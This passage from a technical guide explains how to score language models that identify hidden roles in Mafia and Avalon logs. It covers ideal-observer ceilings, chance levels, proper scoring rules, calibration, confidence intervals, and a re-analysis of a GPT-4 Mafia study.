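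| 9 | 0.280 | 0.302 | 0.360 |
| 10 | 0.248 | 0.256 | 0.240 |

Hypotheses clearly raised the score with six and nine players but lowered it with five, eight and ten. Extra evidence can't make an ideal observer less accurate on average. The drops therefore suggest that the solver misjudges what votes and team choices mean in those games, so its score is not the highest the log allows.

### A best guess that was too good

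The solver gives a single best assignment as well as probabilities. Comparing the two produced the Mafia results that pointed to a leak through player order.

| Mafia, public view | Marginal accuracy | Accuracy of the best assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraints only | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| With hypotheses from the current round | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| With all hypotheses | 0.73 | 0.76 |

With only hard constraints, the formula has nothing to multiply or add, so all the remaining assignments tie with a score of 1. The solver used only the names of people who died at night, yet the assignment it picked correctly identified about three quarters of the mafiosi.

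Luck can't explain this, because if the solver's choice among tied assignments were unrelated to the real roles, its average over 42 games would typically fall within about 0.02 of 0.70. A real clue in the log doesn't explain it either, because a clue would have removed some assignments or changed their scores, which would have raised the marginal accuracy too.

A leak through player order is consistent with all three rows. Player order can affect which assignment the solver picks only when assignments tie. As the solver used more hypotheses to separate tied assignments, the accuracy of its best assignment came closer to the marginal accuracy.

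The paper doesn't confirm the leak. It lists "deterministic enumeration" for Mafia and "file-based ordering" for Avalon-NLU among its settings, but it gives no rule for ties and doesn't describe how the files order the players. An error in scoring the assignments is also possible. Shuffling the players in each game before running the solver would test for the leak. If the leak is the cause, the 0.90 should fall to about 0.70. Until then, the marginal accuracies are safer to use.

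### Learning from how people play

Xu and colleagues chose their weights by formula or by hand. The Avalon agent GRAIL, from *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, learns from human games instead. It represents the game as a factor graph, a network in which some nodes stand for unknowns, such as a player's role, and others for the rules or probabilities that connect them. One node requires exactly two players to be evil. Each player also has a node that gives the probability that they are evil, based on the approved teams, the votes and the mission results so far.

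A small neural network supplies these probabilities. The researchers trained it on more than 100,000 games, without dialogue, from AvalonLogs and the website ProAvalon. Its F1 score for evil players on held-out games was about 0.61 and stopped improving at around 5,000 training games. This score roughly indicates how much votes and missions alone reveal about human players, although a better network might extract more.

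The language model reads the chat and judges whether suspicion of each player should go up, go down or stay the same. GRAIL turns that judgement into a starting probability slightly above, slightly below or exactly at 0.5, then combines it with the evidence from the game. The researchers don't ask the model for a number because language models often handle numbers poorly. They also limit the influence of weaker models. When they gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model more influence, the accuracy of GRAIL's beliefs fell from 0.89 to 0.76, but accuracy stayed close to 0.89 when they did the same with the 405-billion-parameter version.

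GRAIL only approximates an ideal observer. As the paper describes it, the graph does not require a failed mission to include an evil player. In the five-player example, suppose the neural network gave every player exactly the right probability of being evil (2/3 for A, 1/3 for B, 1/2 each for C and D, and zero for E). Combining these under the two-evil rule would still put 2/7 of the probability on the pairs A and B or C and D, both of which are impossible. DeepRole's extra check prevents this kind of mistake. GRAIL would still rank A as the most suspicious player and E as the least, which is mainly what an agent needs to pick a team.

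The researchers tested GRAIL against people in six-player games without special roles. Two people played evil, and a third played good alongside three copies of the agent. None of the 44 participants knew that AI agents were playing. GRAIL's side won 10 of 15 games (67%), while teams using OpenAI's o4-mini won 4 of 15 (27%). The difference had a p-value of 0.054, and with so few games GRAIL's true win rate could plausibly be between about 42% and 85%.

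Three copies of one agent also make up half the players, so the win rate partly reflects how well the copies vote together. Their votes on proposed teams are closer to an observer score. GRAIL was significantly better than both the human players and o4-mini at approving teams of good players and rejecting teams with an evil member.

### Why the ceiling is an estimate

All these methods need to assume something about how liars behave, because the likelihood $P(L_t \mid H)$ depends on it. Go back to the first failed mission in the five-player example, with its single fail card. Suppose evil players decide independently and each plays a fail card with probability $q$. If only one of A and B is evil, the chance of exactly one fail card is $q$. If both are evil, it is $2q(1-q)$. Across the seven remaining pairs, the probability that A and B are both evil is then

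$$\frac{1-q}{4-q}.$$

This is 19% if evil players fail missions 30% of the time, 9% if they do so 70% of the time, and zero if they always do. The log is the same in each case. The rules allow any of these failure rates, so the tester has to choose one or estimate it from other games.

Talk is harder still, since it requires knowing how often a mafioso and a bystander would each make a given remark. DeepRole learned from games against itself, so its calculations assume that others play as it does. Serrino and colleagues found that it still outperformed people, both as a teammate and as an opponent. GRAIL's assumptions about votes and missions come from human play, but they are averages over thousands of players, and a particular liar may behave differently. Its beliefs were less certain against human opponents than against language models, which the researchers take as a sign that people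 lie better. A ceiling estimated from games played by models could therefore be too high for games played by people.

If the hard constraints leave $m$ possible teams, picking one at random is right with probability $1/m$, so the real ceiling is at least $1/m$. In the five-player game, this gives 1/4, and the evidence against A raises it to 1/3. If the solver leaves out useful evidence, as *CSP4SDG* does with votes in Mafia, its score will be below the real ceiling and a good model can beat it. If its assumptions make it overconfident, it will overstate how often the best guess is right, making a model that reasons well look worse than it is.

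A tester can check the solver for overconfidence by collecting the games in which it gave the team it rated most likely a probability of about one third. That team should be correct in about a third of those games. The 20 games in Avalon-NLU are far too few for this check. AvalonLogs has enough games but no conversation, so a tester can use it to check assumptions about votes and missions but not about what liars say.

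## Scoring the answers and setting the chance level

The ideal observer's accuracy is the top of the scale for an observer test. The chance level is the score expected from random guessing, and scores above it indicate skill. Both values depend on how the tester scores answers.

### Scores for a list of names

A game of Mafia might have ten players, numbered 1 to 10, with players 3 and 7 as the mafia. In general, $N$ is the number of players and $k$ is the size of the hidden team $H$. The model's list $\hat{H}$ contains $c$ players, $h$ of whom belong to the hidden team.

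| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if $\hat{H} = H$, otherwise 0 | Whether the model named the whole team and nobody else |
| At-least-one match | 1 if $h \geq 1$, otherwise 0 | Whether any name was right |
| Per-player accuracy | $1 - (c + k - 2h)/N$ | Share of players placed on the correct side |
| Precision | $h/c$ | Share of the named players who are mafia |
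| Recall | $h/k$ | Share of the mafia whom the model named |
| F1 | $2h/(c + k)$ | Balance of precision and recall |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, point out that the harmonic mean is undefined when no name is right, while the formula that uses counts gives zero.

Here is how seven possible answers score in the ten-player game.

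| Players named | Exact match | At-least-one match | Per-player accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 and 5 | 0 | 1 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 only | 0 | 1 | 90% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3, 5 and 7 | 0 | 1 | 90% | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 80% | undefined | 0 | 0 |
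| Everybody | 0 | 1 | 20% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

An answer that names players 3 and 5 scores zero under exact match but gets full marks under at-least-one match. Its per-player accuracy is 80%, the same as that of an answer that names nobody.

If there are $k$ mafia and the model has to name exactly $k$ players, precision, recall and F1 all equal $h/k$, where $h$ is the number of mafia it names correctly, so reporting one of them is enough. With two mafia, the clearest summary is how often the model named both, one or neither.

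### What guessing earns

Ten players form 45 possible pairs. One pair contains both mafiosi, 16 contain one mafioso and one bystander, and 28 contain two bystanders. A model that names two players at random therefore gets an exact match with probability 1/45 (2.2%) and an at-least-one match with probability 17/45 (37.8%). Its expected per-player accuracy is

$$\frac{1 \times 100\% + 16 \times 80\% + 28 \times 60\%}{45} = 68\%,$$

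which is also the random baseline that Xu and colleagues report for Mafia. Expected F1 is 0.20.

Random naming is the wrong baseline for per-player accuracy, because a model that scores 75% does better than random naming but worse than an answer that names no one.

Even a few exact matches are meaningful because they rarely happen by chance. Over 40 ten-player games, random naming produces four or more exact matches only about 1% of the time. At-least-one matches are easier to get by chance, so a model needs many more of them. Even 21 in 40 games would be weaker evidence than four exact matches, since random naming produces that many or more about 4% of the time.

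### When the chance level moves

The chance level rises quickly as the number of suspects falls. The next table assumes two hidden mafiosi and a model that names two of the remaining suspects. Accuracy is calculated only over the remaining suspects.

| Suspects | Exact match | At-least-one match | Accuracy, naming two at random | Accuracy, naming nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2% | 37.8% | 68.0% | 80.0% |
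| 9 | 2.8% | 41.7% | 65.4% | 77.8% |
| 8 | 3.6% | 46.4% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| 6 | 6.7% | 60.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 70.0% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 83.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The second row applies to a ten-player game once the observer knows one innocent, either because the mafia killed a bystander or because the model has a bystander's viewpoint. With two known innocents, the row for eight suspects applies. If the tester still scores all ten players, the two known innocents automatically count as correct answers, which raises random accuracy from 62.5% to 70%.

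A revealed mafioso changes the scores more. If a model is asked for the whole team at the end of the six-player sample game, it can copy Dev's name from the log. This guarantees an at-least-one match and leaves a one in three chance of guessing the other name.

When games differ in size, the tester has to calculate the chance level for each game and average the results. If half the games have ten players and half have six, always with two mafia, the chance level for an exact match is 4.4%. Calculating it from the average size of eight players would give 3.6%.

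Chance also falls if the prompt doesn't give the size of the hidden team. A guesser who thinks one, two and three mafiosi equally likely picks the right size a third of the time, and so gets an exact match in one game in 135. Models use the team size when they are given it. Saad and colleagues tested several detectors on human Avalon games, collecting 20 final answers from each. With a prompt that left out the number, each detector named exactly two players in between 2 and 12 of its answers. With a fuller prompt that included the number, each did so in between 10 and 20.

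### Why extra names can pay

Suppose a model assigns a 100% probability to player 3 being mafia and 50% each to players 5 and 7 being the partner. If it names player 3 and one of the others, its F1 is 1 when the guess is right and 0.5 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.75. If it names all three, its F1 is always 0.80. The third name also raises expected recall from 0.75 to 1, but it cuts the chance of an exact match from 50% to zero.

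An ignorant model gains from the same trick. If it names $c$ players at random, its expected F1 is

$$\frac{2c(k/N)}{k + c},$$

which keeps growing with $c$. In the ten-player game, it is 0.20 for two names, 0.29 for five and 0.33 for all ten. Lipton and colleagues prove that this holds generally: a classifier with no information maximises F1 by naming everyone. They also show that a model with accurate probabilities maximises F1 by naming everyone whose probability is at least half the best F1 it can achieve. In the example with three suspects, that threshold is 0.40, so both players at 50% go on the list.

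In smaller games, a detector can get a misleadingly high F1 by naming every suspect. With four suspects, two of them evil, as in *AVCORP*, naming everyone gives an F1 of 0.67, compared with an average of 0.50 for naming two at random. Saad and colleagues found that training on an F1 reward could teach a detector to name too many players. A tester can prevent overnaming by requiring exactly $k$ names, or reveal it by reporting the average number of names alongside F1.

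The score also depends on how games are combined. If a model names exactly the two mafiosi in one ten-player game and all ten players in another game with two mafiosi, the mean of its two F1 scores is 0.67. Computing F1 once from the total hits and errors gives 0.50, because naming all ten players produces eight false accusations.

### Scores for stated probabilities

A list of names hides how sure the model was. If the model instead gives each player $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being mafia, and $y_i$ is 1 for mafiosi and 0 for bystanders, the two standard scores are

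$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

$$\text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i \ln p_i + (1 - y_i)\ln(1 - p_i)\right]$$

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. In the ten-player game, a model that knows only the number of mafiosi should give each player a 20% probability of being mafia, for a Brier score of 0.16 and a log loss of 0.50. These scores are the chance level. Declaring with certainty that everyone is innocent did well on per-player accuracy, but it does worse than chance on these measures, with a Brier score of 0.20 and an infinite log loss.

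Both scores are proper scoring rules, which *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) defines as rules under which a perfect probabilistic forecast gets the best expected score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) illustrates this with an event whose true probability is 70%. For a player who is mafia with that probability, the expected scores are as follows.

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss | Expected probability on the truth |
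|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.70 |

The honest 70% gets the best Brier score and the best log loss. The last column shows the marginal accuracy that Xu and colleagues use in *CSP4SDG*, where higher is better. It is not a proper score because it keeps rising as the model overstates its confidence, so a model that reports its actual confidence will score worse than an equally well-informed one that overstates it.

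The average log loss becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to even one player who turns out to be mafia. Testers often avoid this by raising any probability below a floor, such as 0.001, to that floor. But *AlphaBet* (2026) shows that the floored score is no longer proper. Suppose a model gives probabilities to all 45 possible pairs and estimates 0.0005 for one of them. Reporting zero for that pair and moving the 0.0005 to a likelier one does not worsen its score. The Brier score needs no floor, so it is the safer main score here.

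### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability should be correct. Accuracy doesn't measure calibration. In the following invented results, three models each name one prime suspect in 100 games, and each is right 60 times.

| Model | Stated confidence | Correct answers | Brier score |
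|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% in every game | 60 of 100 | 0.33 |
| B | 80% in 50 games, 40% in the other 50 | 40 of 50, and 20 of 50 | 0.20 |
| C | 60% in every game | 60 of 100 | 0.24 |

A is badly overconfident. B and C are both perfectly calibrated, but B has a better Brier score because only its confidence helps show which answers to trust. Calibration alone would be a poor target, because a model can achieve it by giving its average success rate as its confidence in every answer.

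Real models in these games look more like A. The overconfidence that Karpov and colleagues found in Mafia players also appears in two more batches of their games. When players in a mixed DeepSeek batch stated a confidence of 80% or more, their confidence averaged 85.6%, but they were right 57.7% of the time. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 86.5% and 49.0%, from 8,714 guesses. These figures exclude "Unknown" answers, which made up 97.6% of GPT-4o-mini's guesses in the opening round.

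Checking calibration takes many games. Even with 50 independent answers at 80% confidence, the observed success rate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

### Intervals by game

Answers from several cut-offs in the same game are not independent. If $m$ is the number of answers per game and $\rho$ the correlation between answers from the same game, the variance of the average score grows by a factor of

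$$1 + (m - 1)\rho.$$

Four cut-offs in each of 20 games give 80 answers. With $\rho = 0.5$, the factor is 2.5, so these answers carry as much information as 32 independent ones. With $\rho = 1$, they carry as much as 20.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the standard error was three times as large when the calculation accounted for questions sharing a passage.

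The simplest remedy is to resample whole games. A program draws 20 games at random, with replacement, from the original 20, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps every answer from each game it draws, computes the score, and repeats the process 10,000 times. The interval is the range covering the middle 95% of those scores. Karpov and colleagues computed their intervals this way.

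With few games, even these intervals are too narrow. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the method on 100 maths problems generated from a varying number of templates. The 95% intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. A 20-game corpus is probably about the smallest for which resampling is reasonable, and six games are too few.

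If there is only one answer per game and the score is simply right or wrong, the Wilson interval is a better choice. For a success rate $\hat{p}$ over $n$ games, with $z = 1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

If a model solves none of 20 games, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 0 to 16%. The usual formula gives zero plus or minus zero, which wrongly implies that the model can never succeed. For this reason, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests. They also found that ordinary resampling makes intervals for F1 too narrow when there is little data.

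### Comparing two models on the same games

Suppose model A solves 10 of 40 games and model B solves 16. Those totals alone are weak evidence that B is better (p ≈ 0.15). But if both models read the same 40 logs, the tester can also look at the games where they disagree.

The same totals can support different conclusions, depending on which games each model solved. Suppose A solved ten games and B solved 16. If B solved all ten of A's games and six more, all six disagreements favour B, and six tosses of a fair coin would all land the same way only 3% of the time. If instead they both solved two games, A alone solved eight and B alone solved 14, chance would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time. When there are several cut-offs, the tester subtracts one model's score from the other's within each game and then resamples the games.

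Because the difficulty of each game cancels out, Miller calls pairing a free gain in precision.

### Repeated runs and shuffled labels

A model may answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this noise from the noise that comes from which questions happen to be in the test. Repeated runs reduce only the first kind. By Miller's calculation, if the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, four runs per question halve the variance of the score, but no number of runs can remove more than two thirds of it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, Wang estimates that combining repeated runs with pairing reduces the smallest detectable difference between typical models from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

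The tester should average the runs within each game before computing an interval. Extra runs are most useful at early cut-offs, where there is little evidence and answers vary most.

Miller advises against setting the model's temperature (the randomness of its output) to zero to reduce noise. At temperature zero, a model that otherwise names the right team in 60% of runs may name it every time, which changes the score as well as the noise.

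Each run can also reshuffle the player labels to keep player order from revealing the roles, with the same shuffles for every model. If a model names different people when only the labels have changed, its answer depends on the labels. Saad and colleagues instead balanced the roles when they generated *AVCORP*, so that each of the ten possible pairs of players was evil in exactly 25 of the 250 games.

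### Refusals and unreadable answers

Leaving out failed answers inflates the score of a model that fails to answer hard games. Suppose a model refuses 10 of 40 ten-player games and solves 15 of the other 30. Its exact-match rate is 50% if the refusals are excluded and 37.5% if they count as wrong. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of calibration on four-choice questions, replaces each refusal or unreadable answer with a random choice at 25% confidence. The equivalent here is to give each refusal the chance score of 1/45 and assign every player a probability of 20%. The exact-match rate is then 38.1%.

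Treating a refusal as an empty list works for exact match and F1 but badly inflates per-player accuracy, where an empty list scores 80%. Saad and colleagues count answers that hit the length limit as empty, which is harmless because they report exact match and F1.

They also delete invalid names before scoring. With the shorter prompt, their trained detectors named the Investigator, the player whose viewpoint they had, in 3 to 15 of the 82 rounds. Deleting that name could turn a wrong list of three into an exact match. A stricter tester would mark the whole answer wrong, or ask the model once more for a valid list and report how often this happened.

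### What to state with the results

A reader can interpret an observer score only if the tester states:

- the number of players and hidden-team members in each game, and whether the prompt gave the team size;
- the viewpoint, the cut-offs and any roles the log had already revealed;
- the formula for each score and how it was averaged over games, with exact match among the scores;
- the chance level for those same games, and what naming nobody or everybody would score;
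- the number of games as well as the number of answers, with intervals computed by game;
- the game-by-game differences between models;
- the model versions, settings, number of runs and treatment of player labels;
- the number of refusals and unreadable answers, and how they were scored.

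## A full test worked through: GPT-4 on human Mafia games

In a 2024 study, Yoo and Kim tested GPT-4 on Mafia games played by humans. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the study is still worth examining closely because they describe the data, the prompt and the results in enough detail for a reader to recompute most of the figures. Some of their conclusions are much better supported than others.

The games came from the corpus of Ibraheem and colleagues. Yoo and Kim dropped six of its 44 games in which the mafia never killed anyone, either because of technical trouble or because the mafiosi weren't playing properly. They randomly split the rest into 23 training games and 15 test games. The test games had 7 to 12 players, with an average of 9.73. Each had two mafiosi and no special roles.

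### From 15 games to 31 logs

Yoo and Kim wanted the model to work from partial information, as players do, so they cut each game at the end of day 2 and at the end of every later day. Each log runs from the start of the game to the announcement of who was just voted out. Three of the test games lasted two days, eight lasted three days and four lasted four days. That gives 15 logs ending on day 2, 12 on day 3 and 4 on day 4.

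The logs are short. The paper reports an average of 15.6 messages and 212 words per game, but these are probably averages per day, since the test games lasted about three days and the whole corpus averages 49 messages per game.

The players have labels from P0 to P11 instead of names, and Yoo and Kim reshuffled the labels for every log. The person called P0 in a game's day 2 log might be P7 in its day 3 log, so a trained classifier can't learn that a particular label tends to be mafia. Votes and deaths appear as messages from an extra speaker called "information".

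The researchers also hid the role of everyone who died, although the real players learned the role of anyone they voted out. Hiding the roles makes an easy at-least-one match less likely, but a player who writes "we got one" the next morning still gives the role away. Yoo and Kim don't describe removing such remarks.

The prompt contained the rules and instructions to think step by step and name the two most likely mafiosi, with reasons. It included no worked examples. GPT-3.5-turbo got the same prompt, and both models ran at temperature zero.

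For comparison, the researchers trained two classifiers based on BERT, the older language model that Ibraheem and colleagues had used. BERT-Multilabel took a game log, scored all 12 labels, and chose the two with the highest scores. In a ten-player game, it could choose a label that belonged to no player. BERT-Utterance took one player at a time, added the word "mafioso" as a mark to everything that player wrote, and estimated the probability that the mark was correct. Players who had written nothing got a probability of zero.

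### What GPT-4 scored

| Method | At-least-one match | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.65% | 19.35% |
| BERT-Utterance | 56.13% | 10.32% |
| BERT-Multilabel | 45.16% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 41.94% | 0% |
| Random choice from 12 labels | 33.00% | 1.74% |
| GPT-4 without votes | 64.52% | 9.68% |
| GPT-4 with votes only | 22.58% | 0% |

GPT-4 named both mafiosi in 6 of the 31 logs, exactly one in 19 and neither in 6. Half of the 62 names it gave were right, compared with the fifth expected from random guessing in a ten-player game.

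The random baseline is too low because it drew two labels out of 12 in every game, although most games had fewer players. With ten players, naming two at random identifies at least one mafioso 37.8% of the time. *Hidden in Plain Text* used the real player counts of 28 games from the same corpus, which averaged 9.46 players, and put chance at 40.29% for at least one mafioso and 2.64% for both.

Even that favors the model, because an observer can rule out the night victims without reading the conversation. In a ten-player game, guessing among the players not killed at night gives the following scores.

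| Log ends on | Night victims | Suspects left | At-least-one match | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | 2 | 8 | 46.4% | 3.6% |
| Day 3 | 3 | 7 | 52.4% | 4.8% |
| Day 4 | 4 | 6 | 60.0% | 6.7% |

Averaged over the 31 logs, random guessing would score about 50% and 4%. GPT-3.5-turbo and BERT-Multilabel look no better than that. BERT-Utterance is only slightly better than guessing on at-least-one match, while GPT-4 is still much better than guessing.

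The 95% Wilson intervals for GPT-4 are about 64% to 91% for identifying at least one mafioso and 9% to 36% for identifying both. These intervals assume that the 31 logs are independent, but the logs overlap because a game's day 3 log contains its whole day 2 log. If logs from the same game have a correlation of 0.5, the 31 logs are equivalent to about 19 independent ones, and the intervals widen to roughly 58% to 92% and 8% to 42%.

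Miller corrects for grouped questions with clustered standard errors, which treat the questions in a group as anything from a single observation to fully independent ones, depending on how closely their scores agree. With so few games, this correction isn't reliable either. In simulations of small tests, Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals built from clustered standard errors also failed to contain the true value at the stated rate. A simpler check uses only the 15 logs that end on day 2, one per game. GPT-4 named at least one mafioso in 12 of them, with an interval of about 55% to 93%. So the finding that GPT-4 beat guessing still holds, though the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

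*Hidden in Plain Text* includes a near-replication of this test. Its detector, GPT-4-Turbo, read the paper's 28 human games with the roles of voted-out players removed. It named at least one mafioso in 58.62% of 87 logs and both in 12.64%, but some of those logs stop after day 1. In the 59 logs that reach day 2 or later, it named at least one in 38 (64%) and both in 8 (14%). GPT-4's higher scores of 81% and 19% suggest that the 15 test games may have made it look somewhat better than it is, though the differences in model and game selection could also explain the gap.

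### What the votes contributed

Without the votes, GPT-4 had at least one match in 20 logs, down from 25. Yoo and Kim call votes a key factor in its predictions, but a net loss of five logs is weak evidence for that. Even if GPT-4 lost its matches in five logs and gained none elsewhere, that result would be no more one-sided than five fair coin tosses all landing the same way, which happens 6% of the time.

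The scores by day are more informative.

| Log ends on | Full log | Without votes | Votes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | 12 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Day 3 | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Day 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The whole loss comes from day 2, apart from one log gained and one lost on later days. Without votes, GPT-4 scored 47% on day 2, about what an observer would get by ruling out the night victims and guessing. By day 3, it did as well from the talk alone as it had with the votes included. That makes sense if players spend day 3 discussing how people voted on days 1 and 2.

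Given only the votes, GPT-4 found a mafioso in 7 logs, down from 25. That drop is far too large to be noise, so the conversation mattered, or at least GPT-4 could not do the task without it.

But 7 of 31 is below chance, and a model that learned nothing from the votes should score at chance. The low score could be luck, since random naming in ten-player games would do this badly about 6% of the time. The day 2 result is harder to explain by luck, because random naming has less than a 1% chance of finding a mafioso in at most one of 15 games.

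GPT-4 may instead have suspected the players who received the most votes. Roughly 70% of the bystanders' votes in these games went to other bystanders, and the mafia had good reason to vote for bystanders too. An observer who named the players with the most votes would then mostly name innocent people, and would do worse than one who ignored the votes. However, in their earlier abstract, Ibraheem and colleagues report that mafiosi spoke more than bystanders and that talkative players tended to be voted out, which should have drawn some votes towards the mafia.

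GPT-4 may also have scored lower because, given only a list of votes, it replied that it couldn't tell or named only one player. Both kinds of answer lower the score, and the paper doesn't report how many there were. The raw answers would settle the cause by showing how often GPT-4 said it couldn't tell and how often it named the player with the most votes.

### Whether GPT-4 beat people

The paper's boldest claim is that GPT-4 surpassed human accuracy. Yoo and Kim measured human accuracy as the share of bystanders' votes, excluding abstentions, that went to a mafioso. They asked GPT-4 to pick only one living player.

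| Log ends on | Logs | GPT-4's pick was mafia | Bystanders' votes for mafia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | 15 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Day 3 | 12 | 50.0% | 32.9% |
| Day 4 | 4 | 75.0% | 14.6% |
| All | 31 | 45.2% | 30.7% |

The paper's text gives the human figure as 28.83%, while its table gives 30.73%, the average over the 31 logs. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the lower number may come from pooling all the votes. The difference hardly matters, because GPT-4's 14 correct picks out of 31 have an interval of about 29% to 62%. That interval includes 30.73%, and its lower end is within a fraction of a point of 28.83%.

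GPT-4 and the players tie exactly on day 2, which has the most games. GPT-4's entire lead comes from the 16 logs that end later, and Yoo and Kim warn against drawing strong conclusions from the four that end on day 4.

Random guessing also works best on the later logs. If a wrong vote on day 3 wins the game for the mafia and the log stops right after that vote, at least half of the surviving players are mafiosi, so picking a survivor at random is right at least half the time. GPT-4 scored 50% on day 3. But in a game the bystanders win, the last log ends with both mafiosi dead, so no living player is a correct answer. Yoo and Kim give no chance level for this version of the question and don't say how they handled those logs.

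GPT-4 and the players were not doing the same task anyway.

| | GPT-4 | Bystanders in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Own role | Has none | Know it, which rules out one suspect |
| Roles of players voted out | Hidden | Announced |
| That day's vote | Sees the full result before answering | Choose before the result is known |
| The conversation | Has all of it in front of it | Had two and a half minutes a day to take part and follow it |
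| Other players' persuasion | Aimed at somebody else | Aimed at them |
| The answer | A best guess | A vote, which may have another purpose |

The last row matters because a bystander who suspects P3 may still vote for P5 if P5 is the only suspect others will also vote for. The players also had little reason to try hard, since their pay did not depend on the result.

The human players probably also did worse because they were taking part in the conversation. Dunbar, Ramirez and Burgoon (2003), in *The Effects of Participation on the Ability to Judge Deceit*, found that people who took part in a conversation judged the other speaker more leniently and were worse at detecting deception than people who observed it. In an experiment reported in *Interpersonal deception*, fifty observers each watched two videotaped interviews with people who either lied or told the truth. The interviewers believed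 the speakers more often than the observers did, and were less accurate. Neither experiment used typed group chat, so the size of the effect in Mafia is unknown, but some of GPT-4's lead could come from observing the game rather than playing it. Yoo and Kim mention this possibility, along with the difficulty players have in remembering a long game.

They also note that GPT-4 improved as games went on while the players got worse, and suggest that the mafia deceived bystanders more successfully late in the game. Selection could produce the same pattern. Two correct votes end a game, so a game reaches day 4 only if at least two of the first three votes removed bystanders. The 14.6% therefore comes from four games in which the players had already done badly.

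An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose half of the groups put 50% of their votes on mafiosi and the other half put 10%, for an average of 30%. If the more accurate groups win on day 2 and stop playing, the average on day 3 falls to 10%, although nobody has become any worse at the game. GPT-4 is given the same late logs, but its own mistakes did not affect which games lasted that long. The paper's formula also does not specify whether a day 4 figure counts only that day's votes or all the votes so far. If it counts them all, the calculation itself produces part of the decline.

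These players are a weak baseline. On day 2 of a ten-player game, a bystander has six living players to choose from. Voting at random hits a mafioso 33% of the time if both are still alive and 17% if one is gone, so the bystanders' actual rate of 33% is at most modestly better than random. People do far better in Werewolf games with special roles. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025) reports that 76.7% of the village side's votes went to werewolves in 51 human matches. *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf* (2024) uses about 1,200 decisions from 300 human games and finds that villagers voted for werewolves more accurately than the GPT models it tested. The percentages aren't comparable with those from the Mafia corpus, because seers and similar roles give Werewolf players information that nobody had in the Mafia games. Still, whether a model outperforms people depends heavily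 on which people it is compared with and what information they had.

### A fairer human baseline

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving the people used as a baseline the same tasks, instructions, response format and access to tools as the model. For this test, they should be people who never played in the games. They would read the same 31 logs, with the shuffled labels and hidden roles, and name two mafiosi in each.

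GPT-4 had the whole text available, so readers should be able to scroll back and take notes. A short quiz on the rules would keep misunderstandings of the game out of the results, and a bonus for correct answers would give readers a reason to concentrate. No reader should see two logs from the same game, because remembering one will affect their answer to the other. Four of the games have three logs each, so getting ten readers for every log takes 30 people. The study would still be small, since each log takes only a few minutes to read.

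The choice of human readers depends on the claim being tested. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which would suit a comparison with people in general. Experienced Mafia players would be harder to beat and probably make a more interesting comparison. The tester should report the average reader's score separately from the score of the group's majority answer, because the majority answer can be more accurate than most of the individual readers. More readers would make the human score on these games more precise, but the test would still include only 15 games.

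The 2023 Avalon test came close to this design, and its human readers beat GPT-4 at identifying evil players. It used a different game and only six logs, but it is a better comparison of people and GPT-4 than the one based on Mafia votes, in which GPT-4 did better.

To compare a model with the players, a tester can question the players privately, as *MafiaScope* does with language models, or measure their suspicion indirectly. In *Detecting ulterior motives from verbal cues in group deliberations*, members of groups with hidden deceivers rated how trustworthy the others seemed. After the introductions, deceivers were rated no differently from anyone else. By the end, their ratings averaged 3.67, compared with 3.92 for the other members. The gap was statistically significant, but so small that it could easily not show up in votes alone.

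### Correct names with faulty reasons

Yoo and Kim prompted GPT-4 to give reasons for its answers, which let them check its arguments. They print two examples in which it named both mafiosi correctly, but in one of them its argument is faulty.

In that game, GPT-4 named P4 and P6, partly because both had voted for P2, whom the group then voted out. It assumed P2 was a bystander, but the log didn't include P2's role. Without that assumption, the votes for P2 could equally have counted in their favour. Yoo and Kim suspect that GPT-4 took the word "execution" to mean that a bystander had died, and report that they couldn't find a prompt that fixed the problem.

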